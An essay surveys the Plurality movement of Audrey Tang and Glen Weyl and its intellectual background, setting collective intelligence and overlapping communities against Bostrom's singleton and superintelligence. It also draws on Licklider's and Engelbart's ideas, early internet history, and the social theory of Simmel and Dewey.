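# Plurality and collective intelligence movements as alternatives to a single superintelligence

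## One superintelligence or many minds: the dispute and the people in it

Plurality is a programme for digital technology that Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese programmer and former minister, and Glen Weyl, an American economist, set out in a 2024 book of the same name. Its supporters want software, voting rules and AI that help people who differ to work together, as an alternative to a future in which one superintelligent machine, or the few people who control it, runs the world. A hacker community in Taiwan, a project inside Microsoft, a Japanese political party and a handful of research organisations share this aim. Their opponents belong to an older line of thought that runs from the statistician I. J. Good through the novelist Vernor Vinge to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who together supplied most of the vocabulary of the dispute.

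### Superintelligence and the singularity

In his 1960s paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than itself, which could do the same again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He favoured building one early because he thought human survival depended on it.

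*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave "singularity" its present meaning, the moment when technology produces minds greater than human ones, after which existing models of the world stop working. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought nobody could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a country which bans it only lets someone else take the lead.

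Vinge listed four routes to the singularity, though readers often think only of a lone computer that wakes up. In the other three, biologists might improve the human brain, large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, or the link between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. He called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification, and expected them to be easier than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. His suggestions included chess tournaments for mixed human and computer teams, and office software that would make a group more effective than its members. Much of this would suit Tang and Weyl, but anyone who builds tools for digital democracy has to answer Vinge's warning about politics, where he thought such software would simply enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules.

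A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. In his 2014 book on the subject, Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms: speed, collective and quality. The EA Forum, a discussion site, has a reference entry on each. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks qualitatively better. Vinge had already illustrated this difference with the example of a dog's mind, which may never reach a human insight even if it runs at enormous speed for a thousand years.

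A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, it does best on work that its members can split up and do in parallel, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. No present company or scientific community qualifies, but a network of people and machines could if it worked well enough. Plurality's supporters mainly propose organising many minds better, so they are not against superintelligence in every sense.

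### What a singleton is

Another of Bostrom's terms, "singleton", makes it easier to state what they do oppose. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

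Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship, as well as a superintelligent machine that no other entity can threaten. He also allowed for a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of people with their own goals, as a liberal state does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. In an early mailing-list post, *Singleton and programming*, Bostrom suggested that a singleton might take as its goal the freedom of humans and their successors to pursue their own ends without coercion.

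Bostrom's case for singletons rests on their shared ability to solve global coordination problems. Rival powers may be unable to stop an arms race that none of them wants, but a single agency at the top could. It could also keep one state or small elite from using a technological lead to seize most of the world's resources. He weighed this against the risk that the singleton turns out badly. When one state among many ruins its economy, others overtake it, its people emigrate, and its neighbours provide a model for reformers. A bad singleton would have no rivals or neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond.

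One way to get there is a technological breakthrough. In the 2005 note, Bostrom described an agency that gains a "decisive lead" in AI or molecular nanotechnology and uses it to prevent everyone else from catching up. He later used the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The holder might be a machine or, equally, a government or company that owns the machine.

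Two questions are therefore separate, at least by definition: how many agencies hold final power, and how capable AI becomes.

| | AI remains a modest tool | AI far exceeds people |
|---|---|---|
| One agency at the top | A world republic or a world dictatorship | A superintelligent machine that nobody can threaten, or a world government that commands such machines |
| Several agencies at the top | The rival states of the twentieth century | Many states, firms or communities with very powerful AI, none able to dominate the rest |

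A world without a singleton can thus be full of very powerful AI. Critics of Plurality doubt that such a world could remain without a singleton.

### The book and its argument

Weyl and Tang's *Plurality* launched on May 20, 2024, according to RadicalxChange's *⿻ 數位 Plurality* (2024). Tang had been an activist programmer before she became Taiwan's first digital minister, and Weyl, who works at Microsoft Research, had earlier co-written *Radical Markets*, a book on redesigning property and voting. They wrote *Plurality* in the open on GitHub, a site where programmers share and revise code. Readers could report a problem with the text or submit a revision, and *Finding Your Dao*, its readers' guide, explains that contributors earned credit and a share in governing the project. In *About the Authors*, Weyl and Tang say that dozens of community members did most of the work. One of them, Vitalik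 Buterin, the founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, mentions in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024) that he supplied a passage on the three-body problem in physics. Weyl and Tang gave up their copyright in *Plurality*, and volunteers have translated the text into more than a dozen languages.

The symbol in the title, ⿻, is a Unicode character that shows two overlapping squares. In *What is ⿻?*, the chapter that defines it, Weyl and Tang briefly describe it as "technology for collaboration across social difference". Their longer definition has three parts. The descriptive part, taken from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, is that people get their identities from the many groups they belong to at once, and that society is neither a heap of isolated individuals nor one solid whole. The value judgement, taken from Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard,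 is that diversity is the fuel of progress, though like any fuel it can explode. The practical part, which is Tang's own, is that engineers should build digital technology that uses this fuel without letting it explode.

*A Widening Gulf*, the chapter on technology and democracy, explains why Weyl and Tang see the problem as urgent. They cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who place free societies in a "narrow corridor" between social collapse and authoritarian rule, and argue that digital technology now squeezes the corridor from both sides. In their account, AI as companies and governments now pursue it centralises power. Models improve with more data and capital, so whoever already holds large pools of both pulls ahead, and other societies feel pressure to permit the same concentration in order to compete. A small group of engineers ends up setting rules for billions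 of people, and an authoritarian government needs to seize fewer choke points. Blockchains and cryptocurrencies push towards social collapse by helping people escape regulation, taxes and collective decisions of every kind, which breaks society into individuals who meet only as traders. Weyl and Tang say social media fragments society too.

The authors acknowledge that they accept some of the complaints against technology even where the data are imperfect, and that the role of social media in polarisation is a matter of significant academic debate. Their economic evidence is firmer but less specific. American productivity growth in the middle of the twentieth century was about double the rate before or since. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo found that in those decades new tasks for workers roughly balanced the tasks that machines took over, and that the creation of new tasks later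 fell sharply. This is a reason to worry about automation, but it is weak evidence about AI or crypto, because the slowdown began about half a century ago, long before the investment boom in both that the chapter charts.

Weyl and Tang place an ideology on each side of the corridor and adapt the names from the computer game *Civilization VI*. Technocracy is the view that AI will produce abundance under the control of a few people, who will then share out the proceeds, perhaps as a basic income. Libertarianism is the view that cryptography and markets will replace politics. Plurality is their name for a third course, which the game calls Digital Democracy. Buterin warns, on Weyl's behalf, that ordinary democracy may stagnate and lose out to both Technocracy and Libertarianism.

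Plurality rejects a superintelligent machine that governs everyone, and dictatorship with or without AI. It also rejects a world with no singleton in which separate individuals buy, sell and leave when they are dissatisfied, because Weyl and Tang think people need to be connected as well as free of a single ruler. A democratic world republic is a harder case. If it preserved many overlapping communities, it would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton without obviously violating the definition of ⿻. Powerful AI is acceptable as long as many communities direct it.

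Weyl and Tang's book is less than fair to Bostrom when it places him among the technocrats and describes his *Deep Utopia* as perhaps the purest expression of that view. In 2005, Bostrom had much the same fear as they do, that a small elite would gain a decisive technological lead and use it against everyone else. He suggested creating a singleton before that could happen, which might share the benefits more equally, whereas Weyl and Tang want to spread the capacity to decide so widely that no such elite can form.

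Weyl and Tang differ more sharply from Vinge, who thought competition made the outcome inevitable. They argue that societies choose the direction of technology through what they fund. They point out that the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone all extended what people could do and owed little to either ideology. These are good examples, but Weyl and Tang's own account of the AI race, in which each society must concentrate data and capital because the others do, is close to Vinge's argument. That account is the part of their case that most needs an answer.

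### "Plurality is here"

The slogan that sets plurality against singularity is older than the book. Tang became digital minister in 2016, and because Taiwan had never had one, people kept asking her what the job was. She answered with a short poem that served as her job description. In Mandarin the word for "digital", *shuwei* (數位), also means "plural", and Tang has explained that she wrote the poem around this double meaning. She recites it in full in a public transcript from about four years later. Each line changes a technical phrase to make it about people. The internet of things becomes an internet of beings, and machine learning becomes collaborative learning. The poem ends by advising that whenever we hear that "a singularity is near, let us always remember that plurality is ...".

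The wording echoes the book titles of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who made Vinge's idea popular. In a later talk, Tang conceded that the singularity may be getting nearer. She wants people to ask whether each new technology serves the diversity of people who collaborate around us or gives more power to a centre.

### The organisations, by date

- 2012: The programmer CL Kao and three friends started g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a Taiwanese community whose members, as Tang describes it, copy government websites, improve them and offer the results back.
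- 2018: Weyl founded RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that develops new voting, funding and ownership rules, in the wake of *Radical Markets*.
- 2023: Divya Siddarth, Saffron Huang and Jasmine Wang launched the Collective Intelligence Project, which tests ways for the public to steer powerful technologies.
- By 2024: Weyl, Jain and colleagues, in *Introducing the Plural Technology Collaboratory*, announced a research group at Microsoft that still has that name and now belongs to the company's Research Catalyst Lab.
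- 2026: Team Mirai, a new Japanese party under the AI engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno, won eleven seats in the House of Representatives, as Jo (2026), in an interview with Anno for HuffPost Korea, reports.

The same few people appear repeatedly in this list. Weyl founded both RadicalxChange and the Microsoft group, which names RadicalxChange and the Collective Intelligence Project among its partners. New_ Public's *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy* reported in 2024 that Tang would join the Collective Intelligence Project as a senior research fellow. Siddarth used to work in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer. RadicalxChange presents Taiwan and Team Mirai as "proof at national scale" and credits the *Plurality* book with inspiring the Japanese party. Because RadicalxChange is describing the work of close allies, an outside evaluation would be stronger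 evidence.

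## Two older visions: the global brain and the computer as partner

Two older lines of thought lie behind the idea of many minds working together. From the 1930s on, several European writers imagined people and their communications joining into something like one planetary mind. Around 1960, a few American researchers set out more modestly to make computers help people think. Weyl and Tang claim the Americans as intellectual predecessors, and they have a fair case, although the most important of those researchers expected the partnership between people and machines to end.

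### From Wells's encyclopaedia to the global brain

In lectures in London in 1936 and in America in 1937, the novelist H. G. Wells complained that the world's knowledge had almost no effect on its politics. He thought the delegates at the Versailles peace conference had used only a small fraction of the political and economic wisdom already available. He proposed a World Encyclopaedia, which he called the beginning of a World Brain. It would be a permanent institution whose editors would collect extracts from the best authorities in every field, set rival views side by side and revise the whole continually. Universities and research institutes everywhere would contribute to it, and it would supply standard volumes to libraries, schools and ministries.

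Wells allowed that the World Brain might be a network with files in several places, and he warned against a "knowledge dictatorship" that overrode universities. He did not want professors to rule, but he did want an intellectual authority strong enough to direct collective life. He had no patience with people who feared that everyone would end up thinking alike, and compared them to people who would like every clock in a town to keep its own time. His end state is therefore one mind with many contributors. Rayward (1999), in *H.G. Wells's Idea of a World Brain*, found ideas of social repression and control in the scheme, and thought they should make readers question later hopes for a global information system.

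Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, thought evolution was heading for unity of its own accord. He used the word "noosphere" for a layer of thought around the earth, comparable to the layer of living things. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he described how people multiply on a closed globe, communicate more and more, and finally converge on a single centre of consciousness that he called the Omega Point. He also held that union differentiates, meaning that people who join become more fully themselves, so his end state is one mind that keeps distinct persons inside it. Near the end of the book, he considered that some people might refuse to join. The noosphere might then split in two, and only the part that chose Omega would reach it.

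Peter Russell, a British writer, popularized the name with *The Global Brain* in 1982. He compared people to nerve cells and telecommunications to the fibres between them. He reasoned that roughly ten billion atoms make a living cell and roughly ten billion nerve cells make a brain that can reflect on itself, so a human population of the same order might produce a new level of mind. This is a coincidence of numbers with no mechanism behind it. Russell's end state is the plainest case of one mind made of many people, although he thought it would go wrong unless individuals first changed inwardly.

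Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), tried to put the global brain metaphor into practice. In the 1990s he and Johan Bollen proposed a World Wide Web that learns from its readers. The software would strengthen a link each time readers followed it, and when many readers went from one page to another by way of a third, it would add a shortcut. The links would adapt with use, much as connections in a brain do. Heylighen later described all people and their machines as one planetary organism, with the internet as its nervous system and nobody in command. He thought this single problem-solving system, made up of many agents, was a likelier future than a lone superintelligent machine.

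The French philosopher Pierre Lévy envisioned many cooperating minds rather than a single one. His 1994 book *L'intelligence collective* starts from the premise that nobody knows everything and everybody knows something. He used "collective intelligence" to mean knowledge that is spread among all people and coordinated in real time so that their skills get used. Its purpose is for individuals to recognise and enrich one another, and Lévy contrasted it with an anthill, where the members are interchangeable and only the colony matters. He also wanted a real-time democracy in which citizens work out positions issue by issue, without having to accept a party's whole platform.

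In Bostrom's terms, any of these would be a collective superintelligence if it worked well enough. It would be a singleton only if it also made decisions as a single agency. Russell imagined it that way, and Lévy feared something close to that.

### Licklider's partnership with the computer

J. C. R. Licklider was an American psychologist who had studied hearing and then the work of people who operate complicated equipment. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), he took his image of symbiosis from the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. His evidence came from 1957, when he tracked what he did during the hours he thought of as work and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments to a common measure, then needed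 only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that one subject, himself, was an inadequate sample.

Licklider concluded that a computer should do the searching, calculating and plotting while the person set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. This required a back-and-forth that was not possible with the machines of 1960. Users handed over a finished program and waited, perhaps for days. Licklider remarked that if someone tried to direct a battle that way, it would be over before the second step of the planning. Computers were also far too expensive for one person to use alone as an aid to thinking. His answer was time-sharing, in which one machine divides its processing time among many users. He imagined "thinking centers" that worked this way, connected by fast communication lines.

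In 1962 Licklider went to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a Pentagon body set up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to run its new computing office. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) reports that eight of the first nine organisations the office funded in 1963 did work related to time-sharing, which the government report behind the office had not mentioned. Licklider brought that goal with him, and in an interview published by the Computer History Museum (2016) he recalled that he went to Washington to promote interactive computing. *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* (Andrew Russell, 2001) quotes him on how he sold the idea. He recalled that ARPA's director was thinking about military command and control, and that he himself thought command and control depended on interactive computing.

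*The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968), by Licklider and Robert Taylor, described the computer as a link between people rather than as a partner itself. Taylor then ran the office that Licklider had set up. They predicted that people would link their files and consoles instead of sending letters, making telephone calls or taking business trips. They also foresaw online communities "not of common location, but of common interest", in a passage that The Living Library reprints. They thought the effect on society would be good or bad depending mainly on whether being online was a privilege or a right.

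Licklider's most political essay, "Computers and Government", appeared in *The Computer Age*, a collection edited by Dertouzos and Moses (1979), which Weyl and Tang date to 1980. It set out two scenarios. In Weyl and Tang's summary, a few corporations dominate and stifle computing in the first, and the whole society mobilises to make computing serve democracy in the second. They list eight ills that he projected for the first scenario, including pervasive surveillance, misinformation and private control of the platforms for public speech. The worry about monopoly was certainly Licklider's, but the wording is Weyl and Tang's and is more typical of 2024 than of 1979.

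The good scenario is less plural than this summary makes it seem. *Comments on Licklider's paper* (1976), by John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", apparently responds to a draft of the essay. The second scenario in that draft centred on a government-organised "Multinet" that would replace the post, the telephone system, most filing cabinets and libraries, and separate computing services. Licklider expected rules written into law and software to become as inescapable as physical laws. McCarthy replied that the plan would create harmful monopolies, and that consumers do better when manufacturers compete for their money than when manufacturers' lawyers compete for the favour of regulators. He pointed out that a home computer industry, with dozens of products and hundreds of shops, had developed before the government had thought of fostering one.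 Vinge's later warning, that software for politics would enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules, applies well to the Multinet.

The Technology Liberation Front's *Government Transparency as the Object of Computing* (2010) quotes the historians Katie Hafner and Matthew Lyon on Licklider's hope that, with home consoles, most citizens would be informed about government and involved in it. They would have taken part through what was largely one system.

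### Engelbart and Nelson

Douglas Engelbart reached similar ideas by a separate route. According to Rheingold (1985), who interviewed him, Engelbart was a young navy radar technician waiting in the Philippines for a ship home in 1945 when he read an article by the science administrator Vannevar Bush about a desk that would store and link all of a researcher's documents. Five years later, newly engaged and with a steady job, he estimated that he had about five and a half million working minutes left and decided to use them to improve people's ability to deal with complicated problems. When he joined the Stanford Research Institute in 1957, a colleague advised him not to tell anyone about this plan because it would sound too crazy.

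Engelbart's 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, gave the approach its name. He treated a person's abilities as a hierarchy, with typing near the bottom and planning or judgement near the top. In his example of an office memo, a machine that makes drafts easy to revise speeds up typing, but it also lets the writer try more arrangements of his ideas and manage a more complex argument. An improvement low in the hierarchy thus lets people reorganise everything above it, and most of the gain comes from that reorganisation rather than from automating the typing.

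It is debatable how collective Engelbart's vision was. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Vision for Humanity* presents his whole career as an effort to raise people's collective ability, and he did talk that way later. In his 1962 report, however, he described his framework as a way to give "direct aid to an individual". Clark, Field and Richards (2010) point out in *Computer networks and the Internet* that collaboration comes up only near the end of the 132-page report, which mentions a "phenomenal boost in group effectiveness" when several people work together through linked stations. They take this for an experimental result, but Engelbart gave the line to Joe, an imaginary user who is showing a visitor around a system that did not yet exist.

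Engelbart had a working version within six years. ARPA paid for much of it. He demonstrated it to a hall full of computer professionals in San Francisco in December 1968. He used a mouse to edit text on a screen, jumped between linked documents, and worked on a shared screen with colleagues about thirty miles away, whose faces appeared beside the text. The demonstration was the first convincing public display of several people thinking together through a computer.

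Ted Nelson, who had trained as a sociologist, coined the word "hypertext" for writing that readers can follow along many paths. In his Project Xanadu, which he began in the 1960s, every link would run both ways, so that an author could see who had commented on a passage. Links on today's web run only one way and break when the target page moves. In Xanadu a quotation would also stay attached to its original, whose author would earn a small payment whenever somebody read the quotation. In *Dream Machines* Nelson predicted that computers would soon enter every medium in which people present things or think. He insisted that Xanadu implement all seventeen of his principles at once, and no full release appeared until the 2010s.

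### The internet as a plural design

In "The Lost Dao" (*dao* is Chinese for "way"), the chapter of *Plurality* on this history, Weyl and Tang argue that the internet began as a plural technology at three levels.

The lowest level is packet switching. A telephone exchange of the 1960s held a line open between two callers through a central switch, and if the switch failed, every call through it failed too. In packet switching, the sender's computer cuts a message into small blocks and labels each with its destination. Each computer along the way passes a block on along any working route, and the receiver puts the blocks back in order. Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, worked out in the early 1960s that a mesh of this kind could survive heavy damage even if its parts were cheap and unreliable. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, rejected his proposal.

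Hypertext is the second level, because it lets readers depart from the single order an author imposes. The third is how the engineers agreed on standards. From 1969, researchers at scattered universities circulated numbered memos called Requests for Comments, which anyone on the network could answer or build on. This process produced TCP/IP, the set of rules that lets separately run networks exchange traffic. Weyl and Tang contrast it with Minitel, a French network whose standards were set by the government.

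Independent historians confirm most of the technical story but give different reasons for it. Baran wanted a command system that could still work after a nuclear attack, so that neither side would be tempted to strike first. Donald Davies, who invented packet switching separately in Britain, wanted to protect the British computer industry from American competition, and his design gave distant users access to a central machine. ARPA's network, the ARPANET, had a third purpose. Clark and colleagues recount that its manager, Lawrence Roberts, listed five uses for it in 1967 and dismissed messages between people as unimportant. Users took to email as soon as they had it, and they made the ARPANET into the network for collaboration that Licklider had imagined.

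A network with many paths can also carry the orders of a single commander, as Baran's was meant to do. Thomas Streeter's *Networks and the Social Imagination* reports that by 1980 packet switching connected banks as well as research laboratories. Streeter warns against inferring the internet's politics from its engineers' opinions, and observes that collaboration among equals suited Cold War institutions well. Roy Rosenzweig's *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors, Hackers* compares four histories of the internet and traces it to both the Cold War military and the counterculture. Weyl and Tang acknowledge that they took much of their account from *The Dream Machine*, M. Mitchell Waldrop's book about Licklider, and a history centred on one man tends to explain too much by his aims.

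They could have made a stronger case by citing a 1970s dispute over two kinds of packet network. In a "virtual circuit" network, the operator's equipment manages each connection, which gives the operator more power. A "datagram" network does little more than forward blocks of data and leaves the rest to the computers at its edges. The internet is a datagram network, whereas the ARPANET was closer to a virtual circuit network. Louis Pouzin, who built a datagram network called Cyclades in France, wrote in 1976 that the political side of the dispute was much more fundamental than the technical side. The dispute shows that design affects who holds power, but Pouzin's contestants were IBM and the telephone monopolies, and ordinary citizens had little part in it.

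### What was lost, and when

The word "lost" in the chapter's title refers to public money. Weyl and Tang argue that opposition to the Vietnam War led Congress to pass the Mansfield Amendments of the early 1970s, which barred ARPA from research without a direct military function, and that believers in small government then cut back public investment in technology generally. As a result, they say, nobody built the common layers for identity, payments and secure data sharing that Licklider and Nelson had thought essential. Companies filled the gaps, with Google and Facebook handling identity, PayPal and Stripe processing payments, and Amazon and Microsoft providing storage and computing power.

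The dates fit this only loosely. ARPA kept funding TCP/IP after the Mansfield Amendments and adopted it for its own network in 1983. In the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, took over the network that connected universities and built a new backbone for it. In 1988 an expert review warmly endorsed the next expansion. The government's large withdrawal came in the 1990s, when the foundation handed the backbone to telecommunications companies. *Plurality* includes most of these facts, but Weyl and Tang date the decisive loss earlier, to around the time of Licklider's essay.

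Lack of money was only part of the problem. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn, who designed TCP, recognised in 1974 that networks with different owners would need some way to keep accounts with one another. According to Clark and colleagues, internet developers then ignored the matter for about twenty years, and the government was still paying for most of that time. Up to 1988 the people who planned the network wrote almost entirely about scientific and scholarly work, where colleagues know one another and don't charge for what they share. Nelson, by contrast, wanted payments and identity built in from the start. The software company Autodesk backed his Xanadu project from 1988 to 1992, but no finished product came of it.

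A narrower version of the argument still holds. Public agencies paid for the protocols that move data, but nobody with comparable authority took charge of identity or payment, and private firms became powerful by supplying them. More public money would have helped only if someone in charge had wanted to spend it on identity and payment.

### Licklider's "fairly long interim"

Weyl and Tang present symbiosis as an alternative to artificial intelligence, but Licklider saw it as a stage that would come before it. He wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" for complex technological systems, and that machines might eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then thought uniquely human. Until then, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. A study group for the Air Force had guessed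 that machines would be doing much militarily significant thinking by themselves by 1980, which would have left about fifteen years to use the partnership. Licklider added that the fifteen years might be ten or five hundred, but that they should be the most intellectually creative and exciting in human history.

Weyl and Tang quote this passage openly, but they cut the words "It seems entirely possible that", which turns a possibility into a flat prediction. The cut does not help their case, because it makes their predecessor sound more certain than he was that people would fall behind.

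Licklider granted the distant future to "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence" because he thought it worthwhile to avoid an argument with them. This could be read as tact, but by writing "other" he counted himself among the enthusiasts. A better defence is that he was writing about ability, and a machine that thinks better than people do need not choose the goals. But he hedged on that too, writing that people would set the goals "at least in the early years."

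His later essay supports Weyl and Tang's case better. They open the chapter with a sentence from it in which Licklider asks that the public get the means to take part in the decisions that will shape its future. That demand does not depend on people being cleverer than machines, just as the right to vote does not depend on being cleverer than a civil servant. It gives a reason for people to keep control, but neither it nor the 1960 paper explains how they could do so once machines could work without their help.

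### Influence and resemblance

Part of this ancestry is documented. Engelbart said that Bush's article got him started, and Licklider and Taylor found him funding. In his later years Engelbart supported a community at Stanford that worked on online deliberation. Beth Noveck, a legal scholar, was a driving force behind its workshops. Weyl and Tang call her a mentor to g0v and credit her early discussion software with helping to inspire vTaiwan, the g0v community's process for debating laws online. Tang was part of g0v and is a good, though not impartial, witness to what its members had read and whom they knew.

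Other connections in the chapter are only likenesses. Weyl and Tang count W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who taught quality control in postwar Japan, among the followers of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. They concede in a note that Wiener's direct influence on Deming is uncertain. The link between packet switching and a society of overlapping groups is also an analogy, since none of the engineers in the chapter designed a network with that society in mind.

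Weyl and Tang mention none of the global brain writers (Wells, Teilhard, Russell, Heylighen and Lévy) in the text or notes of *The Lost Dao*. The omission of Lévy is a pity, because he had argued for a very similar position thirty years earlier. Leaving out the others makes sense, because a planetary mind works better the more closely its parts agree. Weyl and Tang, who take their view of society from thinkers such as Georg Simmel and John Dewey, instead expect people to belong to many groups that never merge, and they see the differences between those groups as a resource.

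Even so, the chapter's most vivid example of success is Wikipedia, the closest anyone has come to building Wells's World Encyclopaedia. Weyl and Tang praise it as a widely accepted source of shared understanding, and cite an audit that found it in roughly 70 to 80 per cent of search results pages for common and trending queries. Wells would have been delighted by its reach, but its editing would have alarmed him because he wanted specialist editors and the approval of outstanding authorities. Wikipedia lets almost anyone change a page, and its volunteers argue over the result. Weyl and Tang accept a common body of knowledge as long as the people who use it can also rewrite it.

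## Simmel, Dewey and Ostrom: the social theory behind Plurality

Weyl and Tang base their preference for many overlapping groups over one planetary mind on their reading of social theory, which they set out in Plurality's *Connected Society* chapter. They criticize modern liberal democracies for having "monist atomist" foundations. Individuals are the atoms, the nation state is the single whole that joins them, and the law gives little recognition to anything in between.

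Weyl and Tang find this pattern in property, identity and voting. Property usually has one owner, who may be a person, a family or a company with one vote per share. Identity starts with a birth certificate from the state, which both sports teams and doctors rely on. In elections each citizen has one vote and the side with more votes wins, regardless of which groups the voters belong to. They write that in most earlier societies, people had customary claims on land, relatives and neighbours recognised them by sight, and councils represented families, faiths and trades.

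They acknowledge that the modern versions won for good reasons. Outsiders who wanted to build something could not work through all the local customs, and a pension office needs one flat list of who should get what. Simple rules also let strangers deal with one another. Any more complicated system has to do these jobs as well.

### Simmel: what makes a person unique

Plurality's account of the individual comes from a chapter of the German sociologist Georg Simmel's *Soziologie* (1908). In *The first web theorist?*, Chayko (2015) explains Simmel's contrast between two ways groups can fit together. Before industrialization, a person's family, neighbourhood and church contained mostly the same people, so the groups lay inside one another like concentric circles. Better transport and communication let people join groups whose members did not know one another. The circles then intersected, and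 each person belonged to a combination of groups that hardly anyone else shared.

Suppose that a trade, a faith, a sports club, a political cause, a home town and a taste in music each include one person in ten, and that these affiliations are independent of each other. The share of people with all six is then (1/10)⁶, or one in a million, which is about 23 people in a country of 23 million, roughly the size of Taiwan. With ten such affiliations the share would be one in ten billion, enough to single out one person on earth. But if the same tenth of the population has all six affiliations, the combination describes 100,000 people in every million, and the other five give no more information than the first.

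Real affiliations fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. Suppose a tenth of people belong to the first of six groups, half of those also belong to the second, half of those to the third, and so on. Then one person in 320 belongs to all six, or about 3,000 in a million. A person with a dozen memberships in one close social circle may therefore be less distinctive than someone with three unrelated ones.

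According to Spykman's *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* (1925), Simmel thought that belonging to several social circles replaces certainty with wavering and may even threaten to split a person in two, although the same conflict can make people more conscious of being one person. Weyl and Tang call the individual "dividual", meaning divided among many loyalties. They conclude that groups produce individuality, so a state is mistaken to strip people of their groups in order to treat them as individuals.

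Other readers of Simmel draw nearly the opposite lesson. Chayko reports that Lee Rainie and Barry Wellman, who study social networks, drew on him for their idea of "networked individualism", in which people rely less on permanent membership of settled groups. If they are right, groups are a weak basis for new institutions because people join and leave them so easily.

Simmel's theory suggests that people could prove who they are through the many circles that know them, with the state as one circle among several. A former employer, a choir and a neighbour would each vouch for part of a person's identity. RadicalxChange's later work on identity tokens tries something similar. But the facts that identify someone to a bank will also identify them to the secret police. Simmel also thought that shared secrets strengthened new groups, as Weyl and Tang mention in the same chapter. A design based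 on his theory therefore has to let people prove one membership without revealing the rest.

### Dewey, Lippmann and the citizen's attention

Simmel's circles keep forming, and the American philosopher John Dewey asked what this means for government. *The Public and Its Problems* (Dewey, 1927) starts with a conversation between two people, which is private if its consequences affect only them. But if they are merchants planning a monopoly, the consequences reach people who had no part in the conversation, and those people share an interest in controlling what happens. Dewey called such a group a public. In his account, a state forms when a public organises to look after that interest.

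Technology creates new publics because it extends the consequences of people's actions to more distant people. Farmers who disliked strong central government found that railways operated across state borders, and that only national rules could control their rates. A dry state could not stay dry once modern transport made it easy to bring in liquor, so southerners who believed in states' rights came to support national prohibition. Existing governments are poorly suited to these new publics, and their officials have an interest in leaving things as they are. Weyl and Tang call these publics "emergent publics". In Plurality's *Social Markets* chapter, they imagine new democratic bodies forming around new technologies as often as start-ups do.

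Dewey was answering the journalist Walter Lippmann, whose *The Phantom Public* (1925) compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row who cannot quite keep awake. In Chicago's 1923 mayoral election, 723,000 of about 1.4 million eligible people voted. Two political scientists interviewed thousands of those who had not voted, and about a quarter said they were wholly uninterested.

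Lippmann's argument was about time more than intelligence. A civics textbook he read described twelve problems of cities alone, but it didn't explain how a voter should decide when to attend to subways in Brooklyn and when to attend to the Manchurian Railway. While a citizen follows one issue, many others change. He followed public affairs for a living and could not keep up, and he had met nobody who could, including presidents and professors. Calhoun (2013), in *The Problematic Public*, summarizes Lippmann's conclusion that insiders and experts do the real work of policy, and that elections serve best to check abuses and resolve crises.

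Dewey thanked Lippmann in a footnote for ideas that ran through his whole discussion, although Weyl and Tang describe a series of debates between the two men. Dewey agreed that few voters could assess a government nitrogen plant at Muscle Shoals, and that films, radio and motor cars had drawn attention away from politics. But he disagreed about the remedy. He thought experts should find facts and make them known, and ordinary people need only judge how those facts bear on their common concerns. He argued that nobody could tell how well people would do this until open inquiry replaced secrecy and propaganda. He also thought that intelligence depends on the tools and ideas in circulation, since a mechanic can talk about ohms and amperes but Newton could not.

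This answer deals well with competence but less well with attention, because judging published facts also takes time. Dewey complained that there were "too many publics". Weyl and Tang say that software could track who has a stake in a decision and let those people take part in much less time. Their one example is an early experiment by Optimism, a blockchain project. Their plan would also multiply the number of publics, and someone who gave ten minutes a week to each of sixty publics would need ten hours a week. A jury seems to me too small to decide for a nation, but a good model for managing people's attention.

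It requires a great deal of time from a few people and nothing from everyone else. Calhoun agrees with Dewey on the value of publics, but still thought in 2013 that the reasons for doubt looked as prominent as they had in 1925.

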